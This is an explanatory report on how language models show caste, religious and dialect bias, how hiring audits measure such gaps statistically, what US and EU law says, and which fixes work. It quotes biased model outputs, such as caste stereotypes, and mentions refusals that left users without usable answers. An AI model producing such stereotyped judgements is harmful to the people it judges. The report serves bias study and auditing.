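Christopher's *OpenAI è molto popolare in India* (2025), the Italian edition of an *MIT Technology Review* investigation, reported that caste prejudice permeates OpenAI's models, although India is the company's second-largest market. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit". When researchers asked who is clever, it overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin".

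The Center gave similar prompts to Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three gave surnames typical of dominant castes, such as Sharma. When asked to name someone doing manual scavenging, the illegal practice of clearing human waste by hand, Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki", whose surname comes from a community that others forced into this work. Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" when it polished an email from a man who had introduced himself as a Dalit researcher. This removed an identity he had chosen to state, though it could pass for tidy editing. The Center gives examples but no counts, so readers can't tell from them how often such outputs occur.

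In their test, Vedula and colleagues convey caste through hints such as a *janeu*, a sacred thread that Brahmin men wear. On ambiguous questions, eight open models had an average bias score of 0.60 for caste, compared with 0.43 for social class, 0.30 for age and 0.11 for religion. Llama-3.3-70B scored highest, at 0.71. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did much better, at 0.23 and 0.15. For most categories, the bias nearly vanished when the question named the group, but GPT-OSS-120B still scored 0.41 on questions that named the caste.

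Some of the effect of hints may come from ordinary pragmatic reasoning. If a reader learns that one person wears a *janeu*, a sacred thread, and is then asked which of two people did something, Grice's maxim of relation leads the reader to assume that the thread matters. Vedula and colleagues checked for this with irrelevant details such as a blue pen, and the models almost always answered that it was impossible to tell. But a pen gives a reader no basis for choosing between the two people, so the check rules out only part of the explanation. Pragmatic reasoning also can't explain why caste scored so much higher than religion, because both were tested in the same format.

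*Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of models, including the Indian BharatGPT, on real profiles from an Indian matchmaking site. The researchers varied the caste and income in each profile, and the models rated the candidate from the point of view of a bride or groom of a stated caste. Average ratings were up to about 30% higher for matches within a caste than for matches between castes. Ratings fell as the gap in rank between the castes grew, and Dalit candidates received an additional penalty.

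One question was how socially acceptable the match would be, and a low rating may be accurate. Only about 5% of Indian marriages in a 2012 survey were between castes, and some inter-caste couples face violence. But a matchmaking site that sorted profiles by these ratings would show fewer Dalit candidates to people of other castes, which would help keep the low ratings accurate.

Even a test made for India can miss local forms of caste. *AmchiBias* (2026) measured stereotypes about groups in Goa with pairs of sentences in English and Konkani. All five models preferred the caste stereotype more than half the time in English (54% to 67%), but three of them fell to between 44% and 52% in Konkani. Vocabulary may be one reason, since Konkani speakers call a Brahmin *Bamon* and have a caste, *Chardo*, that is specific to Goa. A model that hasn't learned these words can't apply the stereotypes attached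 to them, and it will probably also fail to recognise insults that use them.

### Tracing stereotypes inside a model

All these tests assess what a model writes. Tumurchuluun and colleagues used MBBQ to examine where stereotypes arise inside three models with eight or nine billion parameters each. They trained probes to tell text ending in the stereotypical answer from text ending in the correct one. The probes worked best in the middle layers.

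They then estimated how much each layer influences the answer. For a layer with activations a, the estimate is

influence ≈ ∇m · (a_clean − a_corrupted),

where m is the model's margin in favour of the correct answer, and ∇m is how fast that margin changes as the layer's activations change. The clean activations come from a prompt that should lead to the correct answer and the corrupted ones from a prompt that should lead to the stereotype. Influence peaked in the last layer, between 36% and 53% of the network's depth after the probes' peak. A developer who edits the layer where a probe finds the stereotype most easily may therefore be working in the wrong place.

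The probes may have detected a contradiction with the text rather than a stereotype, because the stereotypical answer in the questions used was also the wrong one. A late peak in influence is also unsurprising, since the last layer is the closest to the output.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to stereotypes, switched them off one at a time and measured bias on SHADES. Some removals reduced bias and others increased it. For stereotypes about disability, removing features from one set increased bias on average, while removing features from another reduced it. Only 6% to 18% of the features had a similar effect across English, Spanish and Dutch, and none did across social categories. A correction that works for age stereotypes in English therefore needs to be tested separately for gender stereotypes and for age stereotypes in Dutch.

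### Whether the scores predict harm

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, but models of the same generation wrote the stereotyped stories in *StereoTales*. Critics conclude that multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of how a model behaves in use.

The type of task can greatly change the result. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven models on seven tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose which group should receive authority or resources, it refused 23% of the prompts and chose the stereotypical option in all the others. When it completed sentences about the same groups, it refused under 2%, and 57% of its completions were stereotypical. Across all seven models, 98% of the answers given on the choice task were stereotypical. This contradicts the summary by the researchers, who work for an AI security company, that models resist stereotypes on direct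 questions.

Some of their items are also poor evidence of prejudice. For example, even an unprejudiced historian would choose Brahmin from the options when asked which person "was considered pure and sacred".

Real failures can look very different from test questions. In August 2026, *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (Mitra, 2026) described how Google answered that search with an AI-written summary that Mitra calls Islamophobic. The same search with "christian" or "hindu" did not produce it, though other people reported harmful answers about other groups. Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) covered a test by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle in which the summaries reportedly differed between Indians and other nationalities. A three-option question would not have caught either problem. A single run of a better test might also have missed them, because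 Google's answers seem to vary with place, time and user.

Open-ended tests are therefore worth using, but they have weaknesses. Someone has to decide which free-form answers are harmful, and models' ratings of harm are unreliable. In *StereoTales*, these ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with people's. They were too low for stereotypes about income, education and employment, which were among the most common kinds the models produced. Writing stories also differs from ordinary use, so a model that casts Jewish characters as financiers may still give a Jewish user sound advice about a mortgage.

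Multiple-choice tests are still a reasonable first check if local people wrote or revised the items. A developer should then take requests that users really make, change only the group mentioned, and run each version many times in every language the product supports. People from those groups should read the answers.

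## Deciding whether a measured gap is discrimination

To decide whether a gap between two groups of applicants is discrimination, an employer needs to know what the test compared, how large the gap is and how much of it chance could explain. It also needs to know whether the gap affects anyone's prospects and whether the requirements of the job justify it.

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen written applications for warehouse supervisor jobs. The model passes 60 of 200 applicants who write in a dialect and 90 of 200 who write in the standard variety. These numbers and the variations on them below are invented.

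### How large and how certain the gap is

The pass rates are 30% and 45%. Their ratio is 0.30/0.45 = 0.67, so dialect speakers pass two thirds as often as the others, and the difference is 15 percentage points. Another 400 applicants would have given a somewhat different result. The usual 95% interval for the difference is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants. This gives 0.15 ± 0.094, or about 6 to 24 points. If the company repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but a gap of 6 points would matter much less to applicants than a gap of 24.

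American employers usually compare the ratio with the four-fifths guideline. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. Four fifths of 45% is 36%, so the company would have had to pass 72 dialect speakers instead of 60. The 95% interval for the ratio is

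exp[ln 0.67 ± 1.96 √(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/90 − 1/200)],

or 0.51 to 0.87. The company can therefore be fairly sure that a gap exists, but less sure that the true ratio is below 0.8.

*Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) urged caution about the guideline. If seven of 20 applicants pass in one group and nine of 20 in another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.78, just under the rule's 0.8 threshold. One more pass in the first group raises it to 0.89. The ratio also depends on whether the employer counts passes or rejections. A screener that passes 97% of one group and 99% of another has a pass-rate ratio of 0.98, but it rejects the first group three times as often.

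The guideline covers race, sex and ethnic group, but not dialect. Suppose that 140 of the 200 dialect writers and 60 of the 200 standard writers are Black, and that the screener's pass rate depends only on dialect. It then passes 69 of 200 Black applicants and 81 of 200 others. The ratio is 0.85, which meets the guideline. A company that audits only by race would therefore miss that the screener passes dialect writers two thirds as often as standard writers.

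### Why paired texts need a paired test

The applicants in the two groups may differ in experience as well as dialect. To isolate dialect, the company can write each of 200 applications in both varieties and run all 400 texts through the screener. Suppose the totals are again 60 and 90. The first formula no longer applies, because it is valid only if the two sets of decisions are independent, and a strong application tends to pass in either version.

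Suppose 55 applications pass in both versions and 105 fail in both. The other 40 pass in only one version, 35 in the standard variety and five in dialect. If dialect had no effect, each of these 40 would be equally likely to pass in either version. Forty fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about once in 700,000 attempts. This is the exact form of McNemar's test.

With b = 35, c = 5 and n = 200, the paired interval for the difference is

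[b − c ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)] / n,

or about 9 to 21 points. A test that ignored the pairing would have put the odds of such a result at about one in 500 and given the wider interval of 6 to 24. The conclusion would be the same here, but in a smaller test the wrong method could miss a real gap.

If the model's answers vary from run to run, the company should average several runs of each version before comparing the two.

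### Testing many traits at once

Researchers often test dozens of adjectives or occupations. If a model has no bias on any of 20 traits, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. An auditor who reports only that trait would be presenting a chance result as bias. The same problem arises when an auditor tries ten prompts and publishes only the worst result.

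The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 traits it falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less severe method in 1995. The auditor ranks the p-values (the probabilities of gaps at least as large arising by chance) from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05k/m,

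where m is the number of tests, and reports every gap up to that rank. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03. The limits for these ranks are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the first three gaps count. Bonferroni's method would keep only the first.

Benjamini and Hochberg's method keeps the expected share of reported findings that are false at or below 5%, so it suits a search for traits to investigate further. Someone who wants to show that a particular screener discriminates should choose one outcome in advance, preferably the interview decision.

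### From a hypothetical prompt to a working system

The dialect experiments by Hofmann, Törnberg and Kondapally tested general-purpose models with the researchers' own prompts. None tested a system in use by an employer, which would have its own instructions, application form and cut-off, and often a recruiter who sees the model's recommendation.

The same bias in scores can produce a small or large gap in interviews, depending on where the cut-off falls. Suppose dialect lowers every dialect speaker's score by half a point out of ten, and the company interviews everyone who scores at least 6. Dialect speakers lose an interview if they would otherwise have scored at least 6 but less than 6.5. The interview gap is 4 percentage points if 4% of dialect speakers are in that range, and 20 points if 20% are.

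Hypothetical prompts can therefore show that a model has learned an association, which is a good reason to test products built on it, but we can't use them to predict how many people will lose interviews. A test that finds no association is no more reliable as a prediction, because models' preferences changed easily with the prompt in the cover-letter test by Khan and colleagues.

The best evidence comes from running paired applications through the complete system before it handles real ones, and again whenever the supplier updates the model. The company should also record how often recruiters overrule the model's recommendations. The final gap may be smaller than the model's if recruiters interview many of the people it rejected, but will be almost the same if they accept nearly all its recommendations.

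### When fairness measures conflict

Even an exact measurement of the gap isn't enough to decide whether the screener is fair, because fairness has several reasonable definitions. Under equal selection, both groups pass at the same rate. Under equal error rates, applicants who can do the job pass equally often in both groups, and so do applicants who can't. Under a third definition, changing only an application's dialect doesn't change the decision.

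Suppose the company gives all 400 applicants a practical trial and finds that 80 dialect speakers and 140 standard speakers can do the job. The difference might arise because a college attended mainly by standard speakers teaches the relevant course.

| | Dialect speakers | Standard speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Able to do the job | 80 | 140 |
| Able applicants who pass | 48 (60%) | 84 (60%) |
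| Other applicants who pass | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| All who pass | 60 (30%) | 90 (45%) |

The screener has equal error rates but unequal selection. The conflict is general. If q is the share of a group that is able, t the pass rate of able applicants and f the pass rate of the others, then

selection rate = f + q(t − f).

When t and f are the same for both groups, the selection rates can match only if q matches or if t equals f, in which case the screener can't tell able applicants from the rest. To equalise selection at 45%, the company would have to pass 30 more dialect speakers. Even if all 30 were able, 78 of 80 able dialect speakers would pass, compared with 84 of 140 able standard speakers.

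Even when error rates are equal, a pass also predicts ability less reliably for dialect speakers. Of the dialect speakers who pass, 80% can do the job, compared with 93% of the standard speakers who pass.

The table can't show whether the screener reacts to dialect. It might ignore dialect and check for the college course, in which case rewriting an application in the standard variety would change nothing. Or it might penalise dialect directly and still produce the same totals. Only paired texts can distinguish these cases. But a screener can pass a paired test and still be unfair to dialect speakers. If many of them learned the work on the job, a screener that requires a certificate will reject more of those who can do the work, whatever variety they write in.

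The paired comparison is the right measure for the claim that dialect itself counted against people. Error rates are more informative about the hiring process as a whole, provided that the measure of ability is sound. If that measure comes from supervisors who look down on the dialect, a screener can have equal error rates and still reproduce their opinions. Comparing selection rates requires no measure of ability, so it is useful as an initial warning, and the four-fifths guideline uses it this way.

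### When the job requires the standard variety

Some jobs, such as editing contracts or teaching the language to foreign learners, do require the standard variety. A warehouse supervisor may have to write safety notices that everyone can understand. The employer then has good reason to ask applicants for a sample notice, but little reason to mark down their informal answers, because many people switch varieties to suit the occasion.

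An American appeals court considered a similar question about accent in *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989). Manuel Fragante, who had grown up in the Philippines, came top in a written test for a clerk's job but was turned down because interviewers found his accent hard to understand. The court accepted the decision because the job involved serving the public at a busy counter. It also held that an accent can count against an applicant only if it materially interferes with the work.

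If the company needs standard English, it can justify a lower score for standard English but not for honesty, intelligence or diligence, because a person's dialect mostly reflects where and from whom she learned to speak. The company should have the model score writing and reliability separately, then use paired texts to check that dialect affects only the writing score.

Even where dialect is correlated with education, and education with performance, the company can ask about education or test the skill itself instead of using dialect as a proxy. It would learn more about the applicant from either than from her grammar, and she wouldn't lose the job because of an average for people who talk like her.

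### Whether American law protects dialect

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It doesn't mention dialect or language, so a rejected applicant has to connect her speech to one of the listed characteristics.

Foreign languages and accents are usually connected to national origin. The regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, have long defined national-origin discrimination to include discrimination based on a group's linguistic characteristics. *Workplace Language Rules and the EEOC's Renewed Focus on Anti-American National Origin Discrimination*, an October 2026 article from the law firm Ogletree Deakins, warns that an English-only rule at work may fall under these laws.

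Most AAE speakers were born in the United States, so race is the more natural basis for their claims, though an uncertain one. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that an employer could withdraw a job offer from a Black woman who refused to cut her dreadlocks, reasoning that Title VII protects only characteristics people can't change. A court that followed the same logic might treat a dialect as changeable too.

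She could instead argue disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. The requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones, and the Court held that the lack of discriminatory intent did not excuse them. Congress wrote the idea into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

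1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A paired test is useful at the first step because it separates the effect of dialect on the screener from the effects of other differences between applicants. The applicant would also need evidence that the dialect effect falls more heavily on a racial or national group, and that evidence can be much weaker, as it was with the ratio of 0.85.

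### American enforcement since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC dropped its investigations based on the theory. In the summer of 2026 the Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the FTC stopped using the theory in discrimination cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), which explained how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools, was removed from the agency's website in January 2025.

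The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal outcomes will make decisions based on race to avoid it. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself unlawful discrimination.

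The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate-impact liability only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and it would accept any practice that is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. This is a low bar for a statute whose text is "business necessity". The office's position is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office replies that the facts of that case still showed a serious risk of intentional discrimination.

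The opinion is not a court ruling and doesn't change the statute. Crowell & Moring and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* both stress that disparate impact remains a valid legal theory, and applicants can still sue. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screens applicants for other employers.

A screener that lowers reliability scores because of grammar could be hard to defend even under the Justice Department's reading, since grammar has no plausible bearing on whether a warehouse supervisor turns up on time. The Office of Legal Counsel also accepts that refusing an equally effective and practical alternative can support an inference of pretext. A company takes a risk if it measures a dialect gap, learns that a new prompt would remove it without any drawback, and keeps the old one. But the office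 regards neutral changes as discriminatory if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. If the company changes the prompt because the scores were wrong, it should record that reason.

The four-fifths guideline may soon be withdrawn. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the official timetable projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Withdrawal would not change Title VII, and the ratio would remain a convenient summary. The EEOC states in its regulatory plan that its power to issue binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the guideline was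 never a legal threshold for discrimination.

### State and city rules on automated hiring

Several states and cities have their own rules, which don't depend on federal enforcement. Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring if the effect is to discriminate against a protected class, with no need to prove intent. Employers must also tell applicants and employees that they use AI for such decisions, and may not use zip codes as a stand-in for protected classes.

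California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep relevant records for four years. They also make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to an applicant's claim. Under a separate California rule on national origin, an employer that rejects someone for an accent must prove that the accent materially interferes with the person's ability to do the job.

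New York City requires an annual independent audit of automated tools that substantially help to decide whom to hire or promote. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require figures for dialect, so the warehouse company could publish its racial ratio of 0.85 without ever learning that its dialect ratio is 0.67.

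### European law and the AI Act

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists language among the prohibited grounds of discrimination, but it binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The rules for private employers are mainly in directives and national laws. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers racial and ethnic origin. It lets an employer justify indirect discrimination only if the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. This standard is stricter than the US Justice Department's, which would accept a rational purpose. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, which a paired test could supply, the employer has to prove that there was none.

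Speakers of regional dialects may not qualify as ethnic groups. In 2010 a labour court in Stuttgart ruled that East Germans are not an ethnic group, in the case of a woman whose application came back with a minus sign and the word "Ossi", slang for an East German. A Bavarian whom a screener sends to the farmworkers' stall would probably have the same difficulty claiming ethnic discrimination, whereas a Turkish-German applicant could argue that her way of speaking reveals her ethnic origin.

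The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself, and classifies AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under Article 10, the provider must examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative and reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. A provider that sold a screener in Bavaria after testing it only on standard German might struggle to show that its data met these requirements. Under strict conditions, the Act also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias.

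An employer that uses a high-risk system also has duties, including providing human oversight and telling applicants about the system. If it repurposes a general-purpose chatbot to screen applications, Article 25 can make it the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

These obligations were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for hiring systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, a European applicant who suspects that a screener discriminated has to rely on the older discrimination and data-protection laws.

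## Reducing discriminatory outputs and checking that it worked

A company that finds its screener treats dialects differently can start with remedies that change only the question or the prompt. Other remedies need training data, access to the model's activations or paid reviewers. The company can't assume that the model's supplier has already solved the problem, because preference training reduced models' overt racism but not their covert bias.

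### Changing the task

The warehouse company could ask the model which teams an applicant has supervised, for how long, and what certificates she holds, rather than whether she seems reliable. Her grammar doesn't affect those answers as long as the model processes her wording correctly. Kondapally and colleagues warn that using models to infer traits from language risks reinforcing dialect prejudice, particularly in high-stakes decisions.

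How much dialect bias a test detects can depend heavily on the question asked. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 pairs of sentences in AAE and standard English. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose adjectives for the writers, it picked "lazy" for ten of the AAE sentences and three of the standard ones. When asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble, all three models nearly always answered "unlikely" for both dialects.

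A screener given a narrower task can also look fair while being useless. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) uses the term "Illusion of Neutrality" for a system that looks unbiased because it barely tells candidates apart. The company should therefore check that the new questions still separate applicants who can do the job from those who can't.

Another easy change is to have the model score each applicant separately and let ordinary software sort the scores, because side-by-side comparison made DeepSeek more biased. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that models also favoured superficial features, such as length and an authoritative tone, more strongly when they compared two answers directly.

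Separate scoring reduces the bias without removing it. All three models that Kondapally and colleagues tested still rated the standard tweets as more articulate, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.59 to 0.69. Separate scoring may also reduce accuracy somewhat, since Jeong and colleagues got better results on a standard test when the model reasoned about each answer separately and then compared them.

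### Telling the model to ignore dialect

An instruction is easy to add. Kondapally and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that the same meaning can be expressed in different dialects, and added "Do not let dialect influence your evaluation." The gap between dialects shrank for some traits, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run. The researchers write in the main text that the instruction helped in side-by-side ratings, but in a chart caption they call those gains inconsistent.

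Ullasci and colleagues compared two such instructions with a three-stage process in which one prompt drafts an answer, a second criticises its unsupported assumptions and a third revises it. A language model then scored each answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average score was for AAE than for standard English.

| | No instruction | Ignore dialect | Check for bias step by step | Draft, criticise, revise |
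|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

Both instructions helped Claude and seem to have made Llama worse. After step-by-step checking, Llama classed 14 of the 15 standard writers as people to trust with an important task, but only two of the AAE writers. Without instructions, the figures were 11 and seven. Some of Claude's improvement came from refusing to choose adjectives or names, which is a sensible response to those questions but gives an employer no score to use.

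The three-stage process had the smallest gap for every model, but it needed three calls instead of one. The critic also looked for much the same faults as the judge, so the revised answers may have improved mainly in appearance. In addition, the paired sentences are imperfect matches. For example, "I be tired as hell after workin all day" is ruder than "I am exhausted after working all day" and describes a habit instead of one evening. The study is too small to justify recommending a particular prompt, but Llama's results are a good reason to test any instruction on the model that will use it.

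### Rewriting text in the standard variety

If dialect triggers the bias, a company can have one model rewrite the text in the standard variety before another model reads it. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025) tried this on questions about privacy policies. They used one prompt to translate the question into standard English, a second to answer it, and the first again to check the answer against the original wording.

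GPT-4o-mini's score on questions in rural AAE rose from 0.344 to 0.588, where 1 is perfect. But its score on standard English questions, which needed no translation, also rose, from 0.394 to 0.601, so most of the gain came from the more detailed prompts and the extra check. The gap between the two dialects still shrank, from 0.050 to 0.013. The dialect questions came from Multi-VALUE, the program used in the Rufus audit, and real AAE is probably harder to translate back into standard English.

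The check mattered because translation alone missed some of what users meant. It changed the first answer in 23% of cases. Of those changes, 63% corrected a mistake and 24% introduced one, so the check corrected about 15 of every 100 answers and made between five and six wrong.

Rewriting can also change the meaning. If an applicant writes that "the belt be slipping" at her current warehouse, rewriting it as "the belt is slipping" turns a recurring hazard into a single event. *ViDia2Std* (2026) rewrote Vietnamese dialects in the standard form, which improved sentiment analysis overall, but about 5% of the sentences went from a correct label to a wrong one. In 17.5% of the cases where rewriting made machine translations worse, the rewriter had changed the meaning. A Greek study, *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025), had people rate separately how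 standard the rewrites were and how well they preserved the meaning, which is a good precaution because a fluent rewrite can still be wrong.

One can also object to rewriting on principle, because it leaves the screener prejudiced and makes dialect speakers conform to it. If the company asks applicants to rewrite their own text, they also have to do the work, and those least comfortable in the standard variety have the most to do. Klisura and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce dominant norms. Automatic rewriting is easier to defend as a temporary measure if the company keeps the original, shows applicants the new version and lets them correct it.

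### Fine-tuning for equal scores

Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the AAE and standard English versions of a tweet the same scores. They used the scores the model had given the standard version when rating it alone as the target. If it had rated the standard tweet 3 for intelligence and the AAE tweet 2, training pushed both towards 3. They chose the standard scores because these were less negative, and say they did not mean to treat standard English as the norm. The training adjusted a small set of added parameters on 1,376 examples and took an hour.

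For tweets rated separately, they report that the gap shrank for half of the 12 traits, but they give conflicting lists of those traits. In the detailed results, the gap shrank for laziness, unsophistication and incoherence, among others, and grew for intelligence, articulation and sophistication. The list of contributions at the start of the paper includes those last three among the traits that improved, and a figure caption gives a third list. The confusion may come from the sign of Cohen's d, which is positive for good traits and negative for bad ones in this study, so the same change in d can mean less bias for one trait and more for another.

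When the model rated both tweets together, the gap shrank for only four traits: determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression. It grew for the other eight, including laziness, unsophistication and incoherence. The most likely explanation is that the training examples never included two tweets at once, so the model wasn't trained to give equal scores to tweets shown side by side. The experiment didn't test this. An obvious next step would be to train on pairs of tweets in both orders.

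As a side effect, the training made the model more willing to judge strangers by their tweets. Before training, it refused to rate 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the standard ones, typically citing policies against profiling people. Afterwards, it refused 5% and 3%, so the averages before and after cover different sets of tweets. Fine-tuning on cultural values has also changed unrelated abilities, so a developer should compare refusals and general accuracy before and after training.

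### Steering models that correct AAE

A writing assistant can also discriminate by replacing a user's dialect without asking. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, from July 2026, audited six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers took 17,479 tweets in African American English (AAE) and had Gemini 3 Flash translate them into standard English and then back into AAE. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the examples.

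In the first part of the audit, the models labelled each tweet's sentiment. A label could change between dialects simply because the translation had altered the tweet's meaning, so the main measure counted only natural-sounding examples on which the model gave both AAE versions the same label. Of these, between 13% (Gemma-3-27B) and 48% (Llama-3.1-70B) got a different label in standard English. Llama often gave even the two AAE versions different labels, so much of its 48% probably reflects general instability.

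The second part tested how models continue a text. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". On average, all six gave standard continuations a higher probability, even after AAE. This may be partly because spellings such as "Imma" are rare in any text. When the models had to choose between two continuations of AAE text, four chose the standard one more often, one was evenly split, and Gemma chose the AAE one 63% of the time. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference for standard English.

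To correct this, the researchers built steering vectors from the AAE and standard versions of 7,000 texts. To find the layers that mattered most, they added noise to the AAE words, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and picked the four layers where restoring them moved the model furthest towards AAE. They steered only at those layers, weighting each by its share of the total effect.

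On 2,000 new pairs, before steering, the models chose the AAE continuation after AAE text in 30% to 44% of cases. Steering raised this to between 50% and 66%. The gain was 18 to 24 points, compared with 6 to 12 for fine-tuning. Three native speakers, who didn't know which text was which, thought the steered continuation matched the writer's dialect better in 73% of comparisons and the original did in 10%. They found exaggerated AAE in 5% of the steered texts and 35% of the others.

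Steering made most models only slightly worse at predicting standard English. Perplexity rose by less than 5% in five models but by 19% in Phi-3. At the highest steering strength, Phi-4 matched the dialect of standard text only 68% of the time, down from 89%.

The size of the benefit from steering is uncertain because Gemma's unsteered results differ between tests. Without steering, it chose AAE after AAE text 63% of the time in the audit but only 43% in the steering test. The researchers say the two tests used different portions of the data, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. With steering, the rate was 61%, which is no better than the unsteered rate in the audit.

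Steering also changes which dialect a model writes in, and the study didn't test whether the steered models judge AAE speakers more fairly. An employer would have to check that separately. A writing assistant should preserve the user's dialect when it edits her text and let her choose the dialect of its replies.

### Human review

Human review is the most expensive remedy to maintain, and the evidence for it is mixed. The EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice. HCAMag's *Is your AI hiring system making you racist?* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people mirrored an AI tool's racial bias.

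*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that gender fairness improved when recruiters reviewed AI recommendations. The recommendations alone scored at most 0.70 on a gender-fairness measure, compared with 0.79 when recruiters reviewed them and 0.81 when recruiters searched by hand. The recruiters who reviewed recommendations could also look for candidates themselves, which may have made them less dependent on the recommendations.

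None of these experiments concerned dialect, and a reviewer may share the model's prejudice against it. A reviewer sees only one version of each application, so she can't tell whether the other version would have passed. She is more useful if she scores a random sample before seeing the model's scores, and if the company tells her when to overrule the model. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a reviewer in Europe should apply non-discrimination law and need not accept the supplier's statistical definition of fairness.

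### Checking the fix

The company should first repeat the original paired test. Suppose that of 200 applications, nine now pass only in the standard variety and six only in dialect (invented figures). The gap has fallen from 15 percentage points to 1.5, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to 5.3. A gap that is no longer statistically significant may still exist, so the company should decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate. If the limit is 5 points, this test doesn't quite rule out a gap above it. The same proportions in 400 pairs would, because the interval would run from −1.2 to 4.2.

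A fix may work only for the prompts its developers used. The second test should therefore reword the question and present applicants both separately and side by side. The third should use a cue that was not used in the fix, such as different dialect features or a recruiter's note that names the dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that conclusions about bias can change with the cue. It also offers a practical way to check test material. It combined 546 translated parts into 14,440 dialect prompts, so an annotator could review every part for meaning, naturalness and stereotypes before the prompts were given to any model.

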